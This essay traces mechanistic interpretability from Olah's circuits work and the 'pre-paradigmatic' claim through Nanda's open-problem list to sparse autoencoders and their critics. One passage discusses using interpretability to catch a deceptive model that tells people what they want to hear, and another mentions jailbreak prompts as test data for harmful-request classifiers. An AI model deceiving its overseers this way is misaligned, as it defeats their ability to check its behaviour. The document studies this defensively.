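# The claim that mechanistic interpretability is pre-paradigmatic and full of low-hanging fruit for newcomers

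## How interpretability came to be called pre-paradigmatic, 2020 to 2021

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the algorithms a trained neural network runs, based on its weights and activations. Engineers set up a network and a training procedure rather than writing these algorithms themselves. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right, producing a program that can translate text or recognize a dog but that its builders cannot read. Chris Olah did much of the early work on reading such programs. He led an interpretability team at OpenAI until December 2020 and then helped found the AI company Anthropic.

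Two claims have drawn people into mechanistic interpretability. One is that the field is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet share questions, methods and standards for a valid answer. The other is that it is full of low-hanging fruit, or worthwhile results that take little experience, time and computing power. Either claim can be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both sound like descriptions of a young field. Many easy problems may remain after a field has settled its standards. Beginners may also struggle in a field without standards, because they can produce a result in a week and then find that nobody agrees on how to tell whether it is right. Disagreement among experts about what counts as an explanation therefore does not show that beginners do well, nor does a beginner's success show whether experts agree.

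### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In the image classifiers where this research began, each neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

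Here the x's are the earlier neurons' outputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. Training sets the weights and b, which then stay fixed. The activation changes with every input.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed a way of taking such a network apart. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and their basic unit was the feature: a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve. They held that features correspond to directions in a layer's activations, a direction being a weighted combination of neurons and, in the simplest case, a single neuron. (Researchers still dispute the definition.)

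Their best-supported example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. They generated images to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible, and got curves. The photographs that made it fire most also contained curves at the expected angle. When they rotated those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped firing and its neighbor in the family started. They also tested the neurons on artificial curves and traced the weights leading into and out of them. Finally, they used their understanding of the algorithm to set a group of weights by hand, building a replacement that behaved much like the original. This last test is demanding because a wrong account of how the neurons work would be unlikely to yield a working copy.

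A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out a computation. For example, one neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars. Window detectors excite it when they fire in the upper part of its field of view, and wheel detectors excite it when they fire in the lower part. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can tell from the weights that this neuron responds to windows above wheels.

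In the next layer, the car feature is spread across several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Elsewhere in the network, a single neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated features polysemantic. Their explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. This is geometrically possible because an n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. If cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, later layers can still separate the two features.

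The arrangement saves neurons but makes the researcher's work much harder. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can interpret one at a time. Olah and colleagues called this a major challenge for their program and hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into a larger one in which every feature had its own neuron.

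### Kuhn's stages and the 2020 claim

The word "pre-paradigmatic" comes from Thomas Kuhn, whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes how sciences develop. In the pre-paradigm period, rival schools approach a subject with different questions and methods, and spend much of their effort arguing about foundations. Then one school's work wins over most of the others and supplies a paradigm. Researchers move on to normal science, Kuhn's name for solving puzzles within an accepted paradigm. If enough puzzles resist every attempt to solve them, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis, which may end in a paradigm shift, when they adopt a new paradigm.

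In March 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that Kuhn's account of pre-paradigmatic fields felt "eerily reminiscent of interpretability today", a comparison they credited to conversations with Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind. Their reasons were that people in the field did not agree on what they were studying, what methods to use or how to evaluate a result. They presented this as a drawback, noting that in a field without a paradigm "researchers struggle to be productive". The claim is usually dated to August 2021, when Olah made it on a podcast.

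Interpretability researchers had no standards of their own, so they borrowed them from other fields. Those from machine learning wanted a benchmark that would score each interpretability method. Those from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, wanted user studies to test whether explanations helped people. Olah and colleagues preferred to treat interpretability as a natural science, in which researchers study a network much as biologists study an organism and make claims about it that experiments could disprove.

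A saliency map highlights the parts of a photograph that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. A benchmark would rank the map against other saliency maps, and a user study would check whether people predict the classifier's behavior better after seeing it. Neither would show whether the highlighted pixels caused the answer, and Olah thought that question very hard to pose rigorously for a whole network. He got around this by studying circuits, which are small groups of neurons and the weights between them. A claim about a circuit is small enough to test, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change when a weight is edited. The 2020 article acknowledged that such a claim covers very little of what the network does.

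### What Olah added in 2021

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published the podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, which reached people outside machine learning. Olah largely repeated his argument there. He called interpretability a "pre-paradigmatic science", credited McGrath with the view, and said the field had no shared answer to what the important questions were or how to recognize a valid answer. He again described the two borrowed standards and proposed replacing them with an empirical science, "the biology of neural networks or something like this".

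He was more specific than before about what a paradigm would be. On his reading of Kuhn, a school's choice of which phenomena to study matters more than its theories. As Olah recalled the history, some early students of electricity focused on how charges repel each other and others on current, and the second group prevailed. A circuits paradigm would likewise mean focusing on features and the connections between them, whichever theory of them proved right. He thought this approach or another might win, but also that interpretability might split into several fields.

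It was fair to call the field pre-paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense, because researchers disagreed about whether its subject matter existed. The 2020 article describes a community divided over whether networks contain meaningful features at all. Some researchers treated the existence of such features as almost trivial, while others argued that image classifiers respond mainly to texture, or that neurons which look interpretable mislead the people who study them. Olah also recalled a colleague he respected who had dismissed all interpretability research as "bullshit". However, Olah had no survey of the field and was a party to the dispute, and he said himself that he was biased toward his own work and might not represent everyone fairly.

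The scope of the label is less clear. Olah was describing interpretability as a whole, including saliency maps and user studies, and he used "mechanistic interpretability" for his own, narrower kind of work. People doing that work shared a good deal, including a vocabulary, a model network and a set of tests for claims about neurons. One could therefore accept everything he said in 2021 and still regard mechanistic interpretability as a small paradigm that had yet to attract many followers. The later dispute over the label is partly about this distinction.

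The circuits approach would have to work on networks that people cared about before the wider field accepted it, and in 2021 it was far from doing so. Olah said the largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. He called the difficulty of scaling the main downside of circuits and the one that scared him most.

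Olah replied that features in larger and better models often seemed crisper and easier to understand. Some structures also recur, so understanding one helps a researcher understand many. The curve detectors, for example, are rotated copies of each other, and using that symmetry had simplified their circuits fifty-fold. He added that researchers might find larger structures, comparable to tissues in a body, and look closely only at the parts that bear on safety. If the stakes were high enough, society could pay a thousand people to audit a network piece by piece. Of these replies, only the fifty-fold simplification was a reduction that researchers had already measured. It came from a vision model, where rotation is a natural symmetry, and it would reduce a gap of two million only to 40,000. Olah put his optimism above 50 percent and said he was "probably slightly delusionally optimistic".

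He also worried about polysemantic neurons. He did not know why they form or whether they would become rarer as models grew, since a larger model has more neurons but also more things worth representing. Some features might be spread faintly across many neurons, so a researcher looking at one neuron at a time would miss them.

### How easy was it to begin?

The phrase "low-hanging fruit" also predates the list of open problems that people associate with it, which the researcher Neel Nanda published in December 2022. When 80,000 Hours asked Olah about the future of interpretability, he said that working on it must be like working in a very early scientific field, "where there's so much low-hanging fruit". He thought that anyone who opened up a network and looked carefully would probably find something no one had seen before.

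He was talking about how much there was to discover. His remarks on whether a novice could discover it were more scattered. Few people were doing the work. He described his own approach as a niche whose community gathered in a Slack group, and said that neuroscience had orders of magnitude more researchers. Cost was less of a barrier than in most of machine learning, because many people can study a model that one organization has trained. OpenAI had put up a website, Microscope, where anyone could look up individual neurons in several vision models.

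Olah had only just moved to language models, and he called himself an amateur in the area. He and his colleagues had worked out a couple of simple circuits related to meta-learning, roughly a model's ability to learn a task from its input, and he said it seemed "quite easy". This is weak evidence about beginners, because the question was whether methods from vision models would carry over to language, and Olah had been doing interpretability on and off for about seven years. He also had a company's models to work on, and few amateurs have either advantage.

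Access to models and hardware was a constraint. In the same interview, Olah estimated that safety researchers who depend on other people's models work one to three years behind the newest ones, and said that many academic labs had only a couple of GPUs. He said that one of his recent results, the discovery of neurons in OpenAI's CLIP model that respond both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written name, would have been impossible without access to the latest models. Newcomers could study only models that had been released, which in 2021 did not include the largest language models.

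He warned that his advice on getting started applied only to circuit-style work. He told people to read closely the series of short articles that Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) collected as *Thread: Circuits*, learn network architectures thoroughly, pick up some basic data visualization, and spend a lot of time poking around in models. When a listener asked how to get better at it, he recommended practice, particularly on toy problems in which you choose a behavior and work out how you would build it into a given network by hand. He did this himself when he could not sleep. None of this requires a degree or a large budget, but it does take time. The 2020 article cites "thousands of hours" of studying individual neurons as the basis for confidence in features.

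A second episode, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, contains no promise to beginners. Olah, who has no university degree, got into machine learning when the field was much smaller, which he thought had helped. At Google Brain, then a group of about 30, he found that very few people were asking what went on inside networks. He had also spent six months to a year learning from the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen, who treated him much like a graduate student, and then two years as an intern. He said that almost everyone who writes to ask him whether to go to university should go.

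The same episode does offer a reason why young fields might be easier to enter. Olah compared learning a subject to climbing a mountain that each generation makes higher. Poor explanations, bad notation and half-digested ideas add to the climb. He called this burden research debt, and it tends to be worst in the oldest fields. In 2021 circuits research had little accumulated work to learn, and its researchers took unusual care over their explanations. But a field's age is not the only factor. Drawing on an essay by the mathematician William Thurston, Olah described how someone can kill a field by picking all its low-hanging fruit and leaving the results unexplained, so that newcomers can neither claim credit for redoing the work nor build on it.

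Having little to read does not help a beginner judge which problems are worth working on. Olah called this judgment taste and considered it the hardest part of research to acquire, because a person normally has to finish a project to learn whether it was a good idea. He suggested listing possible problems and asking a mentor to rate each from one to ten. In a field without agreed standards, those ratings depend heavily on the mentor, and most of the podcast's listeners did not have one. Sixteen months later, Nanda's list gave them problems that someone in the field had already chosen and graded by difficulty.

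## Nanda's 200 problems and what beginners did with them, 2022 to 2023

Neel Nanda worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, where Olah mentored him, before becoming an independent researcher. In December 2022, his *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* called the subject "a very young field, full of low-hanging fruit". Olah had said much the same in passing on the 80,000 Hours podcast. To back up this claim, Nanda published a series of posts that listed the problems by topic and graded them by difficulty.

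### The list and its ratings

The problems fall into nine categories. Some concern toy language models of one to four layers, and others concern circuits in real language models such as GPT-2 Small. Further categories cover superposition, how circuits form during training, research techniques and tools, and small networks trained on algorithmic tasks like arithmetic. The rest cover image classifiers, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the features that neurons in language models represent. The list seems to contain more than the 200 problems in its title. *Card View for COP*, an online copy, has nine counts, apparently one per category, that add up to 339.

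Nanda graded each problem from A to D. He guessed that a beginner who had learned the basics could finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks. B problems were also open to beginners but would take at least several weeks. C problems were harder or vaguer, and a single one could easily fill an internship of two or three months. D problems were ambitious and only roughly scoped, so anyone who took one on would have to plan the project first. He called all of these very rough, subjective guesses.

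Nanda's version of the claim is easier to check than Olah's because even a rough difficulty grade is a prediction. If A problems regularly took beginners three months, Nanda was wrong. But the grade covers only how hard a problem is to solve, not whether the answer would be worth having. Nanda used stars to mark the problems that excited him, based on his own taste.

Nanda thought entry was easy mostly because the work required little money or time. Like Olah, he pointed out that newcomers can study models somebody else has trained, and he added that even small models give interesting results. He had written a free software library, TransformerLens, for inspecting and altering the activations inside GPT-style models, and a free online notebook could run models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium. He wrote that people who knew the basics should be able to run a simple experiment on a small model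 in minutes, whereas experiments in ordinary machine learning might take hours or days.

The list's introduction also has caveats that people who repeat the slogan tend to leave out. Nanda picked the problems he thought newcomers could make progress on most easily, and he left out many important ones that were less concrete. Because the list is a sample from the easy end of the field, it cannot show how much of the field's work is easy. He also called good research "a real and difficult skill" that is especially hard to gain without a mentor, and he warned that he could mentor only so many people. He advised newcomers to pick an exciting problem and be happy even if they only learned a lot from it.

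In a companion guide, Nanda wrote that the most common mistake junior researchers make is to build an elaborate explanation of a model's behavior and miss a simple one. A mentor might catch this mistake, and researchers might catch it themselves if the field had a shared standard of evidence.

### One problem worked through: five-digit addition

In one of the starred B problems, Nanda asked whether someone could reverse engineer a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers, and whether its algorithm resembles the one he had found for modular addition.

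A transformer is the type of neural network used in modern language models. It reads a row of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single digits, and predicts the next one. Components called attention heads move information between positions in the row, and neurons then process the information at each position.

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, they run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those pairs right and nearly all of the others wrong, evidently because it had memorized its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

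Nanda and his colleagues worked out the algorithm the network had learned. It represents each number n as a point on a circle, by the values cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network does with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

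Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c equals a + b on the clock. With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high, since cos(2π/113) is about 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). These five scores all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

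The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's output sharply raised its error, while deleting everything except those five reduced the error by 70 percent. As with the hand-built curve detectors, a wrong account would probably have failed this test. But the work took a lot of manual effort, and Nanda was not a beginner. He wrote that the work "would never have happened" without the mentoring he had received at Anthropic.

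Ordinary addition involves carrying, which clock addition does not. Nanda and his colleagues had also trained a network on five-digit sums, and noticed it learned each digit of the answer at a different time. They did not explain why. Philip Quirke tried to at a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research, an organization that brings newcomers into AI safety. In *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, Quirke (2023) reasoned about which subtasks any method of addition must contain. One is to add two digits and ignore carries, and another is to notice when a column produces a carry. The least obvious is to notice when a column sums to exactly nine, because a carry from the right will then pass through it. He ran no experiments, partly for lack of time and partly because of his "low level of knowledge of neural net analysis".

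Later that year, in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied how a trained transformer adds numbers. People add from the right so that they know each carry before they need it, but a transformer writes its answer from the left, so it must produce the leading digit first. Quirke and Barez found that their network calculates each digit of the answer separately, using a few neighboring columns. For the thousands digit, one attention head adds the two thousands digits. Another checks whether the hundreds column produces a carry, sums to nine or does neither, and the third checks whether the tens column produces a carry. The neurons then combine the three results. There are only 60 possible combinations (10 × 3 × 2), few enough for the network to memorize the right digit for each.

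This account implies that the network should fail when a carry starts more than two columns to the right of the digit being written. In 45 + 55, the units produce a carry, the tens sum to nine, and the carry passes through to the hundreds. The network can handle this because the carry starts only two columns to the right of the hundreds. In 445 + 555, the carry has to pass through two nines to reach the thousands, so it starts three columns away, which is out of range. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024), a follow-up, gives 77778 + 22222 as another sum the network gets wrong.

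The failed sums are the best evidence in the paper. Disabling heads gave further support. On sums without carries, removing the head that adds the digits raised the error from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Other parts of the account are less secure, because Quirke and Barez did not test the claim about the 60 combinations or work out how the network calculates the first digits of the answer. Their description does not involve circles or frequencies, which fits Nanda's guess that the trigonometry would not carry over to other problems.

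Quirke was a newcomer. Apart describes him as an IT professional who arrived with "zero AI experience", and *Philip Quirke*, a profile on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, lists earlier work as a software architect, business analyst and manager of teams of up to 30. His coauthor, Fazl Barez, was a researcher at Apart and the University of Oxford. Each experiment took a few minutes on a single cloud graphics chip, which supports what Nanda said about cost. Quirke's case also supports Nanda's caveat about mentors. Working alone over a weekend, Quirke produced an untested hypothesis, while the tested version took longer and was done with an experienced coauthor and Apart's support.

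The list probably did not prompt the work. Neither the hackathon report nor the paper cites it, and Quirke took his question from the research on grokking. There may be an indirect link, because Esben Kran, who organized the hackathon, had commented on a draft of Nanda's introduction. The problem suited a beginner, as Nanda had said, but a beginner could find it without his list.

### How many problems did people take up?

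Nobody seems to have published a count of how many problems on the whole list people worked on. The best record is the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, where Jay Bailey let people register interest in a problem and link to finished work. Its first 98 problems cover the first three categories and the start of the fourth. About 19 of them have links to existing work, nine have only the name of someone who meant to try, and 70 are blank. People were still signing up in May 2025, ten months after Nanda had stopped recommending the list.

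These figures could be too low or too high. Some people will have solved a problem without telling Bailey, and some of the linked work is not by beginners. One entry, on how language models recall facts, is a paper by professional researchers at Google. At least one other link leads to what its contributor calls a partial solution. The spreadsheet has no column for how long the work took, so nobody can use it to check Nanda's time estimates.

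It does show which problems attracted people. Thirteen of the 98 have a plain A rating, and eight of those have linked work, compared with 11 of the other 85. A third of the algorithmic problems have linked work, but none of the 23 problems about toy language models does, although Nanda rated most of those as approachable for beginners. He had written that algorithmic problems excited him less than some of the other categories, and that they were easier "albeit also less useful". So beginners, or at least those who reported back, did the most work on problems that Nanda expected to be less useful.

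Some small projects studied real language models. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, but GPT-2 has to predict the article before it produces that word. In *We Discovered An Neuron*, Clement Neo looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that makes this choice. He used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see how the prediction changes. Patching one neuron at a time, he found a single neuron largely responsible for predicting "an". In a longer write-up with Joseph Miller, he reported that the neuron's output weights line up with the model's internal representation of the word "an". He and Miller used the same pattern to find other neurons that each predict one particular word.

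This is the sort of result Nanda had hoped for, since it needed one released model, one existing technique and a question anyone can understand. But Miller and Neo said they still did not fully know how GPT-2 determines when "an" is right. They had found the neuron that acts on the decision, but not the whole process that leads to it.

The tracker also links to two posts about a network that subtracts two-digit numbers. The posts adapt their analysis from an exercise on modular addition in a public course, so Nanda's grokking result had by then become a template for other people's first projects. A worked example like this makes it easier for newcomers to start, and may also help explain why so many of them chose arithmetic.

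Few weekend projects became publications. In 2023 Apart Research ran 17 hackathons, with more than 1,000 participants and over 170 projects across AI safety as a whole. Of the 24 people it had taken on as fellows, ten had finished their research, with three papers accepted at academic workshops and conferences and five under review. Apart reported these numbers in an appeal for funding, so they are unlikely to understate its success. Starting a project seems to have been much easier than producing work that other researchers would accept.

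### Did the results matter?

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, had given Nanda feedback on the list. In February 2023 he published *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts that criticized the field for concentrating on toy problems. He thought interpretability research should give engineers tools they can use, for instance to find a flaw that someone has hidden in a network. In his view, mechanistic work had produced very few such tools.

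His explanation was that toy problems remove the hardest step. To reverse engineer a network, a researcher has to think of an algorithm it might be running and then check it against the weights. Thinking of an algorithm is fairly easy when the task is sorting a list or adding numbers, because people already know ways to do it, but nobody can write down a program for holding a conversation. Practice on toy tasks may therefore teach people to check hypotheses but not to come up with them for the models that matter.

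Quirke's project fits this criticism well, since he had listed the subtasks of addition before he examined a network. Nanda's work on modular addition fits it less well, because he had not expected trigonometry and found it by noticing periodic patterns in the weights.

Casper also trained two networks, an image classifier and a transformer, on labels that followed secret rules, and challenged researchers to recover the rules from the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had solved both challenges by the end of May 2023. Their solutions showed that the methods can uncover a rule the researcher does not know in advance, which was a fair reply to part of the criticism. But both networks were tiny, and the exercise did not produce a tool for large ones.

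Defenders of toy models could also point to findings that had carried over to larger models. The best example in 2023 was the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated phrase by finding the last time the current word appeared and predicting whatever followed it. Researchers at Anthropic found induction heads in two-layer transformers, then found heads that behave the same way in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Modular addition has since become another example. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that large language models place numbers on a helix and add them with a form of Nanda's clock algorithm. Nanda, who had found the algorithm in a toy model, had guessed that none of the trigonometry would generalize.

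These cases weaken the claim that results from toy models apply only to toy models. They do less to meet Casper's main demand, because knowing that a model adds by rotating around a circle does not help an engineer fix the model. The successes also weren't typical of beginners' work. Anthropic's researchers found the induction heads, and Nanda had trained with the same team.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety in France, went further in August 2023. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he reviewed the reasons people give for thinking that interpretability will make AI safer, many of them from an earlier list by Nanda, and rejected most. On this view, even good results about real models might matter little, because there was no route from understanding a network to preventing harm.

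Segerie mainly criticized the hope of catching a deceptive model by examining its internals. Nanda had used this hope to justify the 200 problems, arguing that a capable model that is honest and one that merely says what people want to hear could give the same answers in every test, so researchers have to examine how the model produces them. Segerie replied that interpretability was nowhere near able to do this, and that researchers had other ways to look for deception, such as putting a model in situations that would tempt it to misbehave. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Nanda argued that behavioral tests cannot be enough in principle, while Segerie argued that in practice they would find more deception than interpretability would. Nothing beginners had produced by 2023 could settle this, since none of it involved a model capable of sustained deception.

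Segerie also objected that too many junior researchers were going into interpretability rather than other technical safety work. Nanda's claim holds for someone who spends two weeks on an A problem and learns a lot, but if several hundred people do the same because the problems are accessible, they give up other work they might have done. Nanda's grades did not reflect that loss, and his stars marked only the interpretability problems he liked best.

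## Sparse autoencoders and the dispute over a paradigm, 2023 to 2026

Beginners could study a toy network one neuron or attention head at a time. Polysemantic neurons made this difficult in larger language models, and in 2020 Olah and colleagues hoped someone would find a way to "unfold" networks containing them. In 2023 two groups showed that a fairly simple tool, the sparse autoencoder, could do something like this. For a while mechanistic interpretability seemed to have found its paradigm, but the tool's later failures reopened the argument over whether the field had ever been pre-paradigmatic.

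### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its first half, the encoder, takes the list of activations x at one point in the larger network and turns it into a much longer list f, most of whose entries should be zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

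Here E and D are grids of weights, e and d are constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Researchers call each entry of f a latent. Each latent has its own direction, a column of D, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following loss small:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows when the SAE uses many latents or large ones, and λ sets its weight. The directions in D have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could keep the penalty near zero by pairing tiny latents with long directions.

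Suppose the activations at some point are only two numbers, but the network represents three features there, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Each number then depends on more than one feature. If only the second feature is present, with strength 2, then x = (−1, 1.73). An SAE whose encoder and decoder both use these three directions takes the dot product of x with each and gets −1, 2 and −1. It replaces the negative values with zero, so f = (0, 2, 0), and the decoder rebuilds x exactly.

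The list (1, 3, 1) would also rebuild x exactly, because the three directions cancel when added together. But with λ = 0.1, its penalty is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for (0, 2, 0), so the penalty favors the list with one active latent. The penalty also makes latents slightly too small. Lowering the active latent from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so training lowers it. Researchers call this shrinkage, and some later designs avoid it by penalizing the number of active latents instead of their size.

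The example also works only because one feature is present at a time. If the first two features both have strength 1, the encoder gives 0.5 for each, and the reconstruction is half the size it should be. SAEs therefore need features to be rare enough that they seldom interfere with each other.

### Success and "normal science"

In October 2023 Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied an SAE to a language model with one layer. Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 that the team had found latents that responded to Arabic, Hebrew and Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. When they trained a second model and a second SAE, they found matching latents. Cunningham and colleagues published very similar results at about the same time as Anthropic. In May 2024 *Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.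 One latent fired on security flaws in code and also on pictures of people clicking past a browser's security warning. When the researchers forced it on, Claude wrote insecure code.

Olah had half expected his research to end in an explanation of why superposition made networks too hard to understand. Now he thought that "some very significant amount of research risk was put behind us", though the project might still fail. He took the results as support for the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that directions in a network's activations have meanings and that the network combines meanings by adding directions. He was willing to assume the hypothesis and see how far it could be taken, and he guessed that doing so was the heart of what Kuhn "would call normal science". He thought the hypothesis could be useful even if it was false, and pointed out that engineers who believed heat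 was a fluid called caloric had built working engines.

This differs from his stance in 2020, repeated in 2021, when he described a field without shared questions. He was now talking like someone who works within a paradigm, though he did not say that the whole field had one.

In the same episode, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a well-known statement of the other claim. Asked what young people interested in AI should do, he recommended mechanistic interpretability as a very new area with perhaps 100 people in it, and said: "There's so much low-hanging fruit, you can just walk by". He gave no example of a problem a beginner could solve. Olah made no such claim in his part of the interview, where he called the work a hard research problem and said that applying SAEs to Claude had taken a lot of GPUs and an enormous amount of engineering.

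### The comparison with linear probes

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how well they rebuilt activations with few latents, and by whether people could make sense of the latents. In 2025 two teams tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, comparing them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations to detect a chosen property. Researchers had used probes since at least 2016. Unlike SAEs, they need labeled examples.

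At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect whether a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) and harmless requests that looked harmful. The team expected SAEs to do well on these prompts because a classifier that used a few meaningful latents should ignore incidental patterns in the training data that a probe might pick up.

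They found the opposite. On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers using a single latent could not fit even the training prompts. Those using about 20 could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost information the task needed.

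SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a classifier could rely on question marks instead of harmful content. The team removed such misleading cues before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covered 113 datasets, so its results don't depend on a single task that might have suited SAEs badly. The questions ranged from whether a headline had made the front page to whether a sentence was grammatical. The researchers found no consistent advantage for SAEs when data was scarce, when one class was rare, when some labels were wrong or when test examples differed from training ones. Where they had plenty of balanced data, they picked the method that did best on held-out examples for each dataset. They chose an SAE for 14 of the 113, and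 including SAEs among the options slightly lowered average performance.

A latent for "living room" looked easy to interpret and scored 0.99 on English sentences. But it scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAEs when a classifier could use every word of a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such SAE classifiers beat probes limited to the last word on 19.6 percent of datasets, but this fell to 8.7 percent when the probes could also use every word. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they described this as a pattern, with promising SAE results disappearing whenever they tried hard to find a good alternative.

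Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. Researchers also disagree about what the studies tested. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts won't necessarily generalize better. Kantamneni and colleagues had conceded something similar. Someone on the DeepMind side replied that the size of the gap still suggested SAEs had missed the right concepts, and that the team had changed its mind because of many results together.

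Marks's objection limits what the probing studies can show about whether SAEs find a model's real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by comparing fully trained SAEs with versions in which they restricted either the directions or the pattern of activity to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behavior. On artificial data whose true features the researchers knew, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while accounting for about 71 percent of the variation. Real activations may differ from the artificial data, but the comparison with random versions used real activations. A good score on the usual tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE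 has found anything the model uses.

The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research and speculated that the field had invested too much in it, though it kept using SAEs to explore data. Others kept developing SAEs. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new variant from its fellows program, whose members call SAEs a valuable tool.

### Splitting and absorption

Two other problems come from the method itself. The first is feature splitting, in which a feature that takes up one latent in a small SAE becomes two or more in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that track a word's first letter. In one SAE, a classifier for words beginning with L improved sharply when it could use two latents instead of one, while a classifier for N barely changed, because the SAE had split L but not N. If the set of features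 depends on the size of the SAE, it is hard to say which set belongs to the model.

The second problem, feature absorption, is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". Both should fire on "lion". But the SAE can add the "begins with L" direction to the "lion" latent, so that the general latent no longer fires on that word. If the two directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, this lowers the penalty from 2λ to about 1.4λ without worsening the reconstruction. A researcher who has labeled the general latent "begins with L" will then wrongly expect it to fire on "lion", and possibly on many other words. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider or sparser SAEs.

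The loss rewards both problems, so they are not failures of training. This makes them good candidates for the stubborn puzzles that Kuhn called anomalies. A better-trained SAE may have more of these problems, so researchers have to ask whether sparsity was the right goal.

### Was there a paradigm to be in crisis?

By 2024, the field had at least three ideas that might count as a paradigm. One was a mathematical description of transformers that Anthropic published in 2021. It describes separately which tokens an attention head attends to and what information the head copies from them. It applies widely, but it leaves researchers with large matrices that they still have to interpret.

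The linear representation hypothesis is more informative about meaning, but it is hard to refute. If a researcher finds no direction for a concept, either the search failed or the concept was never one of the model's features, and nobody has a definition of "feature" that would settle which. Superposition explains polysemantic neurons and gave researchers an obvious next step. But its best practical support came from SAEs, which might produce readable latents merely by grouping similar inputs. Marks, who defended SAEs, agreed that they are closer to clustering methods than to a way of finding the directions a model really uses.

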